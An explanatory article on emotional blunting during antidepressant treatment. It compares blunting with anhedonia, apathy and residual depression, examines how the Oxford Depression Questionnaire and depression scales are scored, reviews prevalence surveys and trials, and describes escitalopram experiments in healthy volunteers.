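# Emotional blunting under antidepressants and brain stimulation, and what it shows about optimizing measured feelings

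## Emotional blunting and how feelings are measured in depression

Emotional blunting is a felt weakening of both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. People report it most often while taking antidepressants, and surveys suggest that around half of those on treatment notice it to some degree. A typical patient might be a woman a year into treatment. The despair that brought her to a doctor has gone, she sleeps and works, and her answers on a depression questionnaire put her in the healthy range. But she doesn't cry at her uncle's funeral, and when her sister has a baby, she says the right things and feels very little.

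Real patients have described much the same. *Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes* (2009), the supplement to an interview study in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, prints each speaker's words beside a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire that runs from 0 to 63, where anything under 14 counts as minimal depression. One woman on the antidepressant fluoxetine, who scored 2, recalled a flat state in which she "didn't feel anything at all" and had no worry, guilt or sense of failure. A man with an anxiety disorder, who scored 5, missed the excitement he used to feel before a holiday. Another woman, whose score of 18 meant she still had some depression, cried when her father died, but it was nothing like the sobbing she had known before, and she wondered whether she had grieved enough. Holguín-Lew and Bell described seven patients who could not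 cry after treatment, even in situations that would once have made them cry. The interview study had looked for people who already blamed their drug, so its quotations are good evidence of what blunting feels like but not of how often it happens.

### Blunting and the conditions it resembles

*Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Ma, Cai and Wang, 2021) points out that psychiatry has no agreed clinical definition of blunting. Most writers use the term roughly as *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) does, to mean that people report weaker emotional responses, both positive and negative, to events that would once have moved them. Love, fear, anger and grief all become less intense. Blunting often begins after someone starts a drug or increases the dose.

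Anhedonia is narrower than emotional blunting. It is a reduced ability to feel pleasure or interest, and it is a core symptom of depression that is often present before any treatment. Someone with anhedonia can still have unpleasant feelings. A lifelong football fan might feel nothing during a cup final, then lie awake that night full of dread.

Apathy is reduced motivation or initiative, often without distress. One of the interviewed patients distinguished it from depression by saying that depression had felt like a barrier to going to a concert, whereas on fluoxetine they could have gone but couldn't be bothered. Someone with apathy may still enjoy the concert if a friend persuades them to go.

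Residual depression consists of the symptoms that remain after treatment, such as low mood, fatigue or poor concentration, and it is usually painful. For example, a woman may be sleeping and eating normally again but still wake most mornings convinced that she has failed her children.

Blunting is most easily confused with anhedonia and residual depression. Pleasure is weak in all three, so asking about it does little to tell them apart. It helps more to ask whether bad news still hurts and whether the flatness changed when the dose did. A doctor who mistakes blunting for residual depression may raise the dose, although De las Cuevas lists lowering it among the things that may help. But depression can also come with numbness, so a patient's feeling nothing at a funeral doesn't show that a drug is responsible.

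Apathy, depression and anhedonia can occur separately, but the patients in whom doctors most need to tell them apart tend to have several at once. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationships between apathy, depression and anhedonia*, pooled questionnaires from 4,578 people. Depression and anhedonia each formed their own cluster in the answers, while apathy split into behavioural, social and emotional clusters. Among 1,419 healthy adults not taking antidepressants, 43% of those with anhedonia had neither of the other two conditions, as did 35% of those with depression and 15% of those with apathy. The overlap was much greater among 37 inpatients with major depression. Of the 33 who scored above the cut-off for depressive symptoms, only one had neither apathy nor anhedonia.

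The term "emotional apathy" in that study is easy to confuse with blunting. Among 153 people on antidepressants, Zhao and colleagues found essentially no correlation between emotional apathy and overall scores on the standard blunting questionnaire (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match). People with more emotional apathy tended to share other people's emotions less.

### Pleasant and unpleasant feelings as separate quantities

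Psychologists mostly measure mood as two quantities. Negative affect covers unpleasant feelings such as sadness, fear and anger, and positive affect covers pleasant ones such as joy, interest and affection. A drop in negative affect doesn't necessarily come with a rise in positive affect. The trial protocol *Effectiveness of a transdiagnostic internet-based protocol for the treatment of emotional disorders* describes the Positive and Negative Affect Scale as having ten items for each, with two separate scores between 10 and 50. Someone with strong emotional blunting would score low on both.

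How someone feels on average is also different from their responsiveness, which is how strongly their feelings change when something happens. Suppose a week contains a promotion that would normally lift a person's mood by 6 points and a quarrel that would normally lower it by 6. If their responsiveness is halved, their mood rises by 3 and falls by 3, and the average for the week is zero in both cases. Someone who recorded only the unpleasant feelings would see them halve and conclude that the person had improved. Detecting the loss requires measuring the pleasant feelings as well, or the size of the swings.

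### The depression scales

Five instruments appear often in research on blunting. Four measure depression, and the fifth, the Oxford Depression Questionnaire (ODQ), measures blunting despite its name.

| Scale | Who fills it in | What the items cover | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Depression Rating Scale | A clinician, from an interview | 17 items, including low mood, guilt, sleep, work and activities, anxiety and bodily symptoms | 0 to 52 |
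| Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) | A clinician, from an interview | 10 items: sadness (two items), tension, sleep, appetite, concentration, lassitude, inability to feel, pessimism, suicidal thoughts | 0 to 60 |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | The patient | How often each of nine depressive symptoms has been a bother in the past two weeks | 0 to 27 |
| Hospital Anxiety and Depression scale (HAD) | The patient | Seven items on depression, most of them about enjoyment, and seven on anxiety | 0 to 21 for each half |
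| Oxford Depression Questionnaire (ODQ) | The patient | 26 statements about emotional experience | Varies with the scoring |

Researchers usually add up all the items to get a sum score, and define remission as a score at or below a fixed cutoff. Chadbunchachai, Vadhanavikkit and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, used the common cutoff of 7 or less on the Hamilton scale. The items on that scale don't all count equally, since a clinician can give up to 4 points for depressed mood or guilt but only 2 for insomnia or weight loss. The MADRS has an item on inability to feel, which is about as close as the two clinician-rated scales come to measuring blunting. But that item contributes at most 6 of the 60 points, so a patient can be quite numb and still meet the cutoff for remission.

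### The Oxford Depression Questionnaire

Guy Goodwin and Jonathan Price developed the ODQ at the University of Oxford from interviews with patients. Its original name, the Oxford Questionnaire on the Emotional Side-Effects of Antidepressants, implied that antidepressants caused the blunting. In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, Goodwin, Price and colleagues argued for neutral wording after finding that blunting scores also rose with the severity of depression.

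The questionnaire has three parts, according to Oxford University Innovation's *The Oxford Depression Questionnaire (ODQ)*. Twelve items concern the past week, and eight compare that week with life before the illness. These twenty make up four subscales of five items each:

- general reduction, meaning that all emotions have less intensity;
- reduction in positive emotions;
- emotional detachment from other people;
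- not caring about things that used to matter.

The remaining six items form an optional subscale, "antidepressant as cause", for people currently on an antidepressant. It records how much patients believe the drug caused the change and whether they have thought of stopping it. A high score reflects what patients believe, and they can be wrong both when they attribute the change to the drug and when they rule it out. None of the subscales measures the loss of unpleasant feelings separately, so that loss can show up only as part of a general reduction in feeling.

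Many studies decide who is blunted by asking one screening question instead of using the full questionnaire. The question lists examples such as feeling "numbed" or "just not caring" and asks whether the person has had such effects. The two methods can give very different rates. In Chadbunchachai and colleagues' sample of 106 patients, 56% counted as blunted by the single question and 89% by a cut-off on the questionnaire's total score.

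The totals are easy to misread because research groups calculate them in two ways. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, scored each item from 1 to 5 and summed all 26, for totals from 26 to 130. Goodwin and colleagues summed only the 20 items of the four emotional subscales, and must have scored each item from 0, for totals from 0 to 80. The median for emotional detachment, which has five items, was 4 in two of their groups, and if items started at 1, the lowest possible score would be 5.

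The two papers report average scores of 85.7 and 35.1 for blunted patients in remission, but roughly three-quarters of that difference comes from how the totals were calculated. Subtracting the 17.6 points from the antidepressant-as-cause items, and one point for each of the other twenty items, reduces 85.7 to about 48. That leaves a gap of 13 points between the two surveys, which also defined remission differently.

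Some papers are internally inconsistent. Chadbunchachai and colleagues describe items scored from 1 to 5, which makes 26 the lowest possible total, but 11% of their patients scored below 26. They label totals from 26 to 52 as minimal blunting, while *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* uses the same 26-to-130 range and treats totals of 50 or more as substantial blunting. A total of 50 means an average answer just under 2, on the unblunted side of the midpoint. ODQ totals from different studies should not be compared without checking the scoring, and percentages "above the cut-off" need even more caution.

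Changes in score within one study are safer to compare, because a change is the same whether items are scored from 0 or from 1. The size of a change still depends on the number of items. In *Validation of the Oxford Depression Questionnaire*, Christensen, Fagiolini and colleagues put the smallest change that matters to patients at 16 points for the twenty-item version and 20 points for the full one.

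### Antidepressant drugs and implanted stimulators

Nerve cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals, such as serotonin, into the narrow gap between them. The releasing cell normally takes much of the serotonin back, a process called reuptake. A selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) blocks this process, so more serotonin stays in the gap. Fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline, citalopram, escitalopram and paroxetine are all SSRIs. SSRIs are the most widely prescribed antidepressants, and patients usually need several weeks to find out whether one helps, as the University of Oxford's *Using an antidepressant* explains. Related drugs, the SNRIs, also block the reuptake of noradrenaline. Bupropion, which several studies use as a comparison, acts on noradrenaline and dopamine and has little effect on serotonin.

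Researchers have not settled how more serotonin relieves depression or how SSRIs cause blunting. Ma and colleagues describe two leading ideas. Serotonin may act directly on the frontal lobes, which help to regulate emotion, or it may damp the dopamine cells that respond to reward and to unpleasant events. A more radical view, which De las Cuevas calls the drug-centred model, is that antidepressants work by putting people into an altered state rather than by correcting a disease. Blunting would then be part of the drug's effect on everyone who takes it, and whether it was welcome would depend on how much pain the person had been in. Few studies have tested this model against the view that antidepressants correct a disease.

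In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places thin electrodes in a chosen region of the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually below the collarbone, much like a heart pacemaker. Clinicians can then change the strength and frequency of the pulses, or which electrode contacts deliver them, without another operation. DBS is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. In depression, researchers have mainly tried it in people who had not improved with drugs and psychotherapy. Some newer devices record brain activity and adjust the pulses automatically (closed-loop stimulation). A drug spreads through the whole brain, and a dose change takes days or weeks to show its effect. With DBS, a patient's mood can shift within minutes as a clinician adjusts a setting, and the worry is more often about too much good feeling than too little.

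### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

Clinicians using antidepressants or brain stimulation have to decide when to increase the treatment. In *Evaluation of Emotional Adverse Effects of Antidepressants*, a follow-up study of 98 patients with major depression, the rule was to raise the dose at any visit where the MADRS depression score had fallen by less than half since the start. The score was the target, but it was also a proxy for recovery, which was the actual goal. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships central banks relied on tended to break down when the banks used them to set policy. Similarly, when nobody is trying to lower a depression score, most people with a low score feel well. Once a treatment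 is chosen and adjusted to lower the score, anything that lowers it counts as success, even if patients feel less sadness, guilt and fear only because they feel less of everything. Goodhart's law alone can't establish whether antidepressants or stimulators have this effect, so the question has to be settled by evidence.

Arguments about blunting often go wrong by using evidence about one of three questions to answer another. The first is whether the treatment causes blunting. Depression can numb people by itself, so answering this requires comparing people who get the treatment with similar people who don't. The second is whether the measure detects blunting. A trial's only scale could miss blunting caused by a drug, or it could pick up numbness that was there before treatment. The third is whether blunting is bad for the person. One woman over 65, whose daughter was going through a long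 bad patch, told interviewers she didn't think she could have coped if she had still cared as much as she used to, and she was certain that sertraline helped.

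## Patients who recover on SSRIs and feel flat

The woman who felt nothing on fluoxetine and the man who missed his pre-holiday excitement both took part in an interview study at the University of Oxford. The study is still the most detailed account of what people on SSRIs mean when they say they feel flat. The researchers recruited through a poster, letters from three general practices and local psychiatrists, and accepted only people who blamed an SSRI for unwanted emotional effects. Of the 92 people who got in touch, 24 didn't qualify, usually because they hadn't noticed any such effects, and 38 gave interviews.

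The patients had taken their SSRI for a median of 23 months. Just over half (21) had minimal depression on the Beck inventory, but 13 were still moderately or severely depressed, and illness alone could explain some of what those 13 described. One mother on fluoxetine, whose score of 31 indicates severe depression, said she no longer felt an instant love for her children and had to make an effort with them.

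### What the Oxford patients described

All 38 said their unpleasant emotions had become weaker or rarer, and almost all said the same of pleasant ones. Many no longer looked forward to things, or got less out of music, hobbies and company. In *Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes*, a man on paroxetine with a Beck score of 7 said beautiful scenery used to move him deeply but no longer did. Some patients knew which emotion a situation called for but experienced it only as a thought. One woman knew what to say to a friend who had had a stroke, but noticed that she was just being logical when she would normally have been trying not to cry.

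Most felt detached from other people, often including their partners and children, and almost all had stopped caring about things that used to matter to them. One woman got further into debt and couldn't worry about it, and another reacted more slowly than usual when her daughter hurt herself. A few patients connected their numbness with thoughts of self-harm or suicide. A woman who scored only 2 on the Beck inventory at her interview remembered considering suicide calmly and almost without emotion, whereas such thoughts had come with panic when she was depressed.

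Patients described benefits too. One said she and her son had a wonderful relationship while she was on the drug, because she was less irritable. Another worried less about what people thought of her and found decisions clearer. Most had at some stage welcomed feeling unpleasant emotions less strongly, because it ended a period of severe distress and let them get on with ordinary life. Many no longer wanted this effect once they were well enough to want to grieve or worry when they had reason to.

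### How common blunting is

Goodwin and colleagues tried to measure the rate of emotional blunting with an online survey in September and October 2010 and published the results in 2017. Two of the four authors worked for Servier, which sells the antidepressant agomelatine and also paid for the Oxford interviews. The researchers invited 7,966 people with depression from consumer panels in Canada, the United States and Britain. The treated patients had taken an antidepressant for at least two months and had no more than mild depression. Of the 669 who took a single antidepressant, 310 (46%) reported at least mild emotional effects.

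Patients were asked about emotional effects "of your antidepressant", so someone who felt numb but blamed the illness might well have said no, and someone else might have said yes because the wording suggested a cause. The rate of blunting was slightly higher in men (52%) than in women (44%), and for most drugs it was between 43% and 56%. Bupropion had the lowest rate, 33%, which fits the idea that serotonin is involved. But only 40 people were taking it, and five more blunted patients would have raised its rate to the average. Duloxetine, an SNRI, had the highest rate, 75% of 36 people.

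Other surveys have found higher rates. De las Cuevas cites one by Read and colleagues in which about 60% of 1,829 antidepressant users in New Zealand reported blunting. A later international survey by Read and Williams, described in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part II* (2022), asked some 1,400 users about adverse effects "as a result of taking the antidepressant", and 71% said they felt emotionally numb. Volunteers for a survey about side effects are probably not typical of people on antidepressants. Prompting also affects the results. When Read and other colleagues asked 342 users open questions instead of showing them a list of effects, only 5.8% mentioned blunted feelings. The true rate could be well above 5.8%, since people don't mention everything they have experienced, but a list can also lead them to count an ordinary flat week as a drug effect.

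In the largest of these surveys, *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting in patients* (2024), Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues asked 3,376 Japanese patients on antidepressants whether they had felt numbed, detached or uncaring in the past six weeks. The question did not suggest a cause. 67% of the patients said yes. More than half of these called the experience mild, and 10% of the whole sample called it severe. The researchers worked for Takeda and Lundbeck or at university hospitals, and the patients reported their own diagnoses. Patients who said they had never had such an experience still averaged 49.8 on the ODQ, almost exactly the Hong Kong study's threshold for substantial blunting.

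Among patients at a hospital clinic in Thailand, Chadbunchachai and colleagues found that 45% of those in remission reported emotional blunting on the single question, compared with 66% of those not in remission. A clinician rated the patients' depression, so "remission" is more trustworthy here than in an online panel. But each group had only 53 patients, and all of them were taking an antidepressant.

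Christensen and colleagues surveyed 752 patients in Brazil, Canada and Spain, but included only people who had already reported blunting, so the survey can't show how common blunting is. Of the patients counted as in remission, 25% called their blunting extremely severe. But these patients had classified themselves, and they counted as in remission if they felt much better, even with some symptoms left. Among them, 83% still had anxiety and 52% still lacked interest in things.

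A July 2022 search of the medical literature found 50 articles on apathy or blunting under antidepressants, most of them surveys and case reports. The rates for patients taking only SSRIs ranged from 20% to 92%. The 92% comes from a review of outpatient records that looked for apathy and also found it in 61% of patients on other antidepressants. A reasonable summary is that about half of treated patients will say yes when asked about blunting, but that includes many whose blunting is mild and many who are still depressed. The share who have recovered, feel markedly flat and wouldn't feel flat without the drug must be smaller, and none of these surveys can measure it.

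Doctors notice emotional blunting less often than patients report it in surveys. About a third of the patients with blunting in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey hadn't told their physician. The most common reasons were that they didn't know how to describe it (43%) and that the physician hadn't asked (42%). In a Dutch reporting system for side effects, 11% of 258 patients on antidepressants reported apathy, but no clinician reported it in any patient.

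### Whether patients mind

Goodwin and colleagues also asked the 310 blunted patients to rate how blunting affected their daily lives, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). About as many rated the effect negative (37%) as positive (38%), and 25% chose the midpoint. Patients with more severe blunting tended to rate its effect more negatively (a correlation of −0.42), and men's ratings were slightly more negative than women's.

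In Japan, 65% of blunted patients rated their distress at 6 or more out of 10. The scale ran from "not painful" to "very painful", so patients who were glad of the change could not record that, which may make patients' views of blunting look more negative than they were. Asked separately about recovery, 67.5% thought blunting would hinder it.

Many patients see both benefits and drawbacks to SSRIs. One of the Oxford interviewees said she would refuse a switch that turned off all her lows if it also took away excitement and hilarity. Another was sure that her SSRI blunted her, but she preferred that to depression. But in Christensen and colleagues' survey, 39% had stopped their antidepressant or considered stopping because of its emotional effects, and patients who stop may relapse.

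In an October 2026 article, De las Cuevas, a psychiatrist at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife, calls blunting "therapeutically ambivalent" and suggests why judgements of it differ so much. During an acute episode, weaker emotions can protect someone from overwhelming distress and help them function again. Months or years later, when the same person takes the drug mainly to prevent a relapse, there is little distress left to protect them from, and the flatness feels like a constraint or a loss of self. He concludes that blunting can be either a benefit or a side effect, and that doctors should ask about it repeatedly and decide with the patient whether to keep the dose, lower it, change the drug or plan how to stop it carefully.

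His article is a narrative review without new data, and the best support for the change over time comes from the Oxford interviews. One patient there said, much as he does, that there comes a point when the antidepressants have done their job and the numbness starts to be bad. The surveys fit this account less well. If blunting becomes a burden as people recover, patients with the fewest depressive symptoms should mind it most, but Goodwin and colleagues found the opposite. Patients with a very positive view of their blunting averaged 6.4 on the depression half of the HAD scale, and those with a very negative view averaged 9.5. In *Part II* of the international survey, 65% of patients in the acute phase said that blunting had a significant impact on their quality of life, compared with 36% of those in remission.

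These survey results don't refute De las Cuevas's claim. Depressed patients tend to be more blunted, and they may judge everything more negatively, including their blunting. The surveys also compared different people at one time, while his claim is about the same person at different times. To test it, researchers would have to follow patients from the first weeks of treatment into long remission, asking them the same question throughout. He calls for such studies himself.

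### Drug effect, leftover depression, or both

If SSRIs cause blunting, it should appear or deepen after treatment starts, worsen as the dose rises and lift when the drug stops. If blunting is a remaining symptom of depression, it should be present before treatment and fade with the other symptoms, whether the patient takes the drug or a placebo. The same patient can also have both kinds, first from depression and months later from the drug.

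Evidence from the first months of treatment favours leftover depression as the explanation for blunting. Ivashchenko, Grass and colleagues (2026), in *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline*, followed adolescents who had entered a Moscow psychiatric hospital with depression and suicidal thoughts or attempts. The adolescents' median ODQ score fell from 65 to 38.5 over eight weeks on sertraline, while their answers to the items on emotional change since starting the drug stayed about the same. The study began with 133 adolescents and ended with 88, it had no untreated group, and many patients were also taking other drugs. But in the 16-week study of 98 adults, blunting also fell as depression improved, and it was lower in patients who reached remission.

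A patient's blunting score can fall even while the drug adds to it. Suppose depression contributes 40 points to the score at the start and 10 after eight weeks, while the drug adds 10. The total drops from 40 to 20, which looks like pure recovery, but the drug causes half of the remaining blunting. Detecting this effect requires a placebo group.

*Emotional blunting with bupropion and serotonin reuptake inhibitors in three randomized controlled trials* (2022) is the best evidence that the flatness is leftover depression. Two of the trials, pooled, compared venlafaxine (an SNRI), bupropion and placebo in 1,150 patients, and the third compared escitalopram with bupropion in 514. After eight weeks, at most 6% of patients were more blunted than before treatment, with no significant difference between the groups. About 20 to 25% still couldn't feel normal emotions. In the pooled trials, blunting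 was associated with worse depression, more suicidal thinking and poorer sexual function, but the associations were almost the same on placebo. If these drugs caused new blunting that clinicians could see in one patient in ten, more than 6% should have become more blunted.

However, the trials lasted only eight weeks and measured blunting with a single MADRS item on inability to feel. Many of the Oxford patients first noticed their flatness later, as they began to recover. The trials are strong evidence against the idea that SSRIs quickly numb most people who take them, but much weaker evidence about the effects of longer treatment, such as in a second year.

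The effects of changing the dose or stopping the drug suggest that the flatness comes from the drug rather than from leftover depression. One Oxford patient cut her sertraline from 50 mg to 25 mg because she hardly responded to anything on the higher dose. Another felt as if she were sitting behind herself after her fluoxetine was doubled. Several said their emotions came back when they stopped. In 1990, Hoehn-Saric and colleagues described five patients whose apathy cleared up or improved after a lower dose or a different drug. Two of them had panic disorder, not depression. A year later, the same group reported on a 23-year-old man who became apathetic on a high dose of fluoxetine for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Blood flow in his frontal lobes also fell, and both changes had reversed four weeks after he stopped the drug. Leftover depression is a poor explanation for the apathy in these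 three patients, who were not being treated for depression.

Case reports can establish that a drug effect happens but not how often, because doctors write up the cases that seem to show an effect. There are also exceptions. Two men who became mildly apathetic on low doses of venlafaxine improved when their doctors raised the dose. Some people on web forums said their numbness had lasted for months or years after they stopped taking the drug, which could be a lasting drug effect, returning depression or a change unrelated to the drug.

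Improvement after a change of treatment is also easy to misread. In one double-blind trial, 423 patients whose depression was in remission on an SSRI, but who were still apathetic, switched to either duloxetine or escitalopram. Apathy fell by similar amounts in both groups. It also fell in 60 patients who were already taking escitalopram and stayed on it. People who enter a study when they are unusually apathetic will often be less apathetic eight weeks later regardless of treatment, and the same must be true of many patients whose doctors lower their dose.

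Remitted patients should provide the cleanest test, since they have little depression left to cause blunting. Goodwin and colleagues compared 140 blunted patients on medication who had few depressive symptoms with 150 recovered people who had been off antidepressants for at least two months. The treated patients averaged 35.07 on the blunting questionnaire, and the recovered people averaged 25.73. The researchers concluded that blunting is associated with antidepressant treatment even when current depression is similar.

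The comparison is weak because treated patients filled in the questionnaire only if they said yes to the screening question, whereas the recovered people off medication filled it in whether or not they felt blunted. In the Japanese survey, patients who said yes scored about 26 points higher on 26 items than those who said no, equivalent to about 20 points on the 20 items used here. If half of the treated patients in remission were blunted and averaged 35, and the other half averaged 15, the whole group would average 25, the same as the people off medication. The gap between blunted and unblunted patients may be smaller in remission than in the Japanese sample, so the treated group could still average higher than the people off medication, but this survey doesn't establish that it does.

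Its evidence on the other side also needs careful reading. Blunting correlated with depression scores at 0.52, and at 0.67 in Japan, but the questionnaires partly ask about the same things, such as loss of enjoyment. *Emotional blunting associated with SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction*, by contrast, found no relation between blunting and Hamilton depression scores, although it studied only 15 patients, all chosen because an SSRI had affected their sex lives. Chadbunchachai and colleagues found no significant correlation among their patients in remission, but people in remission all have low depression scores, which leaves little variation for blunting to correlate with.

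The separate parts of the ODQ are more informative than the total. In the international survey, patients in the acute phase scored 3.1 points higher than those in remission on loss of positive emotions and on not caring, but only 1.0 higher on general reduction, the weakening of all emotions. In Thailand too, only positive emotions and not caring differed significantly between patients in remission and the rest. Goodwin and colleagues found that general reduction was the part most clearly tied to being on an antidepressant. So depression seems mainly to reduce pleasure and concern, while any drug effect probably shows up most in general reduction. *Part II* also found that, with the other parts held equal, patients with more general reduction functioned slightly better. This pattern comes from surveys without random assignment, so it still needs a proper test.

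Patients often suspect both their depression and their antidepressant of causing the blunting, and their answers depend on how they are asked. When Christensen and colleagues asked about the cause, 56% of patients named their depression, 27% named depression and the drug together, and 6 to 10% named the drug alone. Yet 45% of the same patients agreed that their antidepressant was preventing them from feeling their emotions in some way.

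A 24-week double-blind trial randomly assigned patients to escitalopram or agomelatine, which doesn't work by blocking serotonin reuptake. The two drugs relieved depression about equally well. Among the 45 patients who filled in the blunting questionnaire, 60% on escitalopram felt that their emotions lacked intensity, against 28% on agomelatine. Things that had mattered before the illness no longer seemed important to 53% on escitalopram and 16% on agomelatine. This counts against the view that blunting is just the part of depression that the usual scales pick up, because patients with similar depression scores should then have been similarly blunted. But the researchers suggested that blunting might be a symptom that depression scales miss and that agomelatine treats better. Even with random assignment, the trial couldn't show whether escitalopram had caused the blunting or only failed to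 remove it, because there was no placebo group.

Depression and SSRIs probably both cause emotional blunting, and their shares change during treatment. Randomized trials support the claim that depression accounts for most of the blunting in the first weeks. An SSRI probably keeps some people flat after their depression has lifted, but the evidence for this comes mainly from what happens when individual patients change their dose or stop taking the drug, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people are affected.

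When doctors can't tell whether the drug or the depression is making a patient feel flat, some psychiatrists have suggested raising the dose first. If the drug is the cause, the apathy should get worse, whereas lowering the dose by mistake could bring on a relapse. There is very little evidence for this approach, and it makes some patients more numb in order to find the cause.

Goodwin and colleagues proposed giving antidepressants to healthy volunteers, in whom any blunting could not be left over from depression. If the volunteers felt no blunting, it would be unlikely to be a simple side effect of the drugs. A psychiatrist writing on the blog Real Psychiatry (2022) points to an older experiment in which volunteers took fluoxetine for five weeks and none reported blunting, although the researchers asked only about their mood and health problems.

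## Escitalopram in people who were never depressed

Blunting in healthy volunteers can't be left over from depression, as Goodwin's group pointed out. Results from patients are harder to interpret, even after they recover. McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010) note in *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli* that they had earlier found that people who had recovered from depression and took no medication still had weak brain responses to chocolate. In a patient on an SSRI, the same weak response could come from the drug or from the past illness.

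Several laboratories have given healthy people escitalopram or citalopram, a mixture of two mirror-image molecules of which escitalopram is the active one. These experiments can show whether an SSRI can cause blunting by itself, but not how it affects depressed people, because a drug might dampen a healthy person's enjoyment and still restore a depressed person's.

The experiments also bear on how SSRIs relieve depression. One theory is that they correct a negative bias. Depressed people tend to overreact to negative feedback, respond too little to reward, and react faster to negative emotional material than to positive. On this theory, an SSRI starts to shift the bias within days, and mood improves later, after weeks of less negative impressions. McCabe's group had found some support for this in healthy people, whose perception and memory of emotional material became more positive after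 a week on citalopram. A rival theory is that SSRIs constrain all emotional responses. Suppose a boss praises a woman taking an SSRI one day and criticises her the next. If the drug corrects a negative bias, the criticism should bother her less than it would without the drug, but the praise should please her at least as much. Both should affect her less if the drug constrains all emotion.

### A model of learning from wins and losses

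Most of the experiments use simple games in which people find out by trial and error which option pays off. Researchers then fit a model of reinforcement learning to each person's choices. In the model, every option has a value, which is roughly how good the player expects it to be. After each turn the value changes according to a simple rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

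The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the player expected. Suppose a picture has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. A win counts as 1, so the prediction error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.6. A turn without a win counts as 0, so the value drops to 0.4. Many versions of the model use separate learning rates for rewards and punishments, since people may learn more from one than from the other.

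A further rule, called softmax, turns values into choices. With two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sensitivity × (value of A − value of B)))

Reinforcement sensitivity in this formula is how strongly expected rewards and punishments influence a player's choices. A player with zero sensitivity chooses at random, and as sensitivity increases, the player more reliably chooses the option with the higher expected value.

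If A has a value of 0.8 and B a value of 0.2, a player with a sensitivity of 5 chooses A about 95% of the time. If sensitivity falls by 2.77, to 2.23, the player chooses A only about 79% of the time. The player still knows that A is better, and has learned it just as quickly, but that knowledge has less influence on their choices. The effect depends on the starting sensitivity. For someone who starts at 10, the same fall lowers the choice of A from 99.8% to 98.7%, a change nobody would notice by watching them play.

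### About 26 days on escitalopram

The fall of 2.77 comes from an experiment at the University of Copenhagen, which Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) reported in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*. They gave 32 healthy people escitalopram and 34 placebo for an average of 26 days. A staff member assigned the volunteers so that the groups matched in age, sex and IQ. The escitalopram group took 10 mg for three days and then 20 mg, a normal dose for depression. Blood tests confirmed that they took it. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who was taking the drug.

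In the main game, volunteers repeatedly chose between two patterns on a touchscreen. One pattern was right on 80% of turns and the other on 20%, and these odds swapped without warning halfway through. Reinforcement sensitivity was 2.77 lower on escitalopram (90% interval 0.40 to 5.29). Both learning rates were similar in the two groups, as was "stickiness", the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the outcome.

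That interval is wide enough to include both a drop too small to matter and one that would greatly change how someone plays, and a 95% interval calculated from the same figures would extend roughly to zero. The standard measures of the task, such as the number of errors and how often people switched, didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both results can be true because the model uses the whole sequence of choices, and people with high sensitivity can lose some of it without making many more mistakes. But the finding therefore depends on the model being a good description of how people play.

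A separate game gave the finding some independent support. A first choice usually led to one of two further stages and occasionally to the other, and the player then won or didn't. People on escitalopram were less likely than those on placebo to repeat a first choice after a win, and here the 95% interval excluded zero. But in the raw proportions, the gap appeared only after wins by the unusual route, when people repeated their first choice 81% of the time on escitalopram and 88% on placebo. After wins by the usual route, the figures were 92% and 91%. A player who understands the game has a good reason to switch after a win by the unusual route, because the other first choice leads to the winning stage more often. Langley and colleagues found no significant difference in this kind of planning, but the pattern still fits poorly with the idea that wins in general had lost some of their influence.

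The volunteers also did tests of attention, memory, self-control, emotion recognition and moral judgement. Escitalopram had no significant effect on any of them, so it didn't make people generally slower or duller. Questionnaires also showed no significant effect on mood or anxiety. The only effect they showed was on sexual function, with people on escitalopram reporting more difficulty with orgasm. Montejo's *The sexual acceptability of agomelatine versus escitalopram*, a larger nine-week trial with 133 volunteers, also found more sexual dysfunction on escitalopram than on agomelatine. Langley and colleagues suggest that less pleasure might explain the orgasm problems, but they call this speculative because SSRIs could also affect orgasm in other ways.

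Some volunteers may have worked out from side effects which group they were in. When the researchers asked at the end, 53% of those on escitalopram guessed that they had taken it, compared with 16% of those on placebo. If nobody had been able to tell, the two percentages should have been about the same, though Langley and colleagues describe the 53% as chance level. They argue that volunteers knowing their group is unlikely to explain a change in only one measure. That is reasonable, although someone who suspects they are on a drug might well take a guessing game less seriously.

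The researchers connected the result with blunting. In Technology Networks' *Emotional “Blunting” From Common Antidepressants Explained*, the senior researcher, Barbara Sahakian, says SSRIs take away some enjoyment as well as some emotional pain, and that the study shows this is because people "become less sensitive to rewards". That claim goes further than the data. The study found a change in how people chose between patterns, but it didn't find that they enjoyed anything less, unless the orgasm problems count as reduced enjoyment.

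### Chocolate, mouldy strawberries and brain scans

McCabe and colleagues had tested something closer to enjoyment. They randomly assigned 45 healthy people to a week of citalopram, placebo or reboxetine, an antidepressant that blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline instead of serotonin. On the last day, the volunteers lay in a brain scanner while thin tubes delivered half a millilitre of liquid chocolate or an unpleasant strawberry drink into their mouths, sometimes with a picture of chocolate or mouldy strawberries. In other trials, they saw only the picture. After each trial, they rated how pleasant the taste or picture had been and how much they wanted it.

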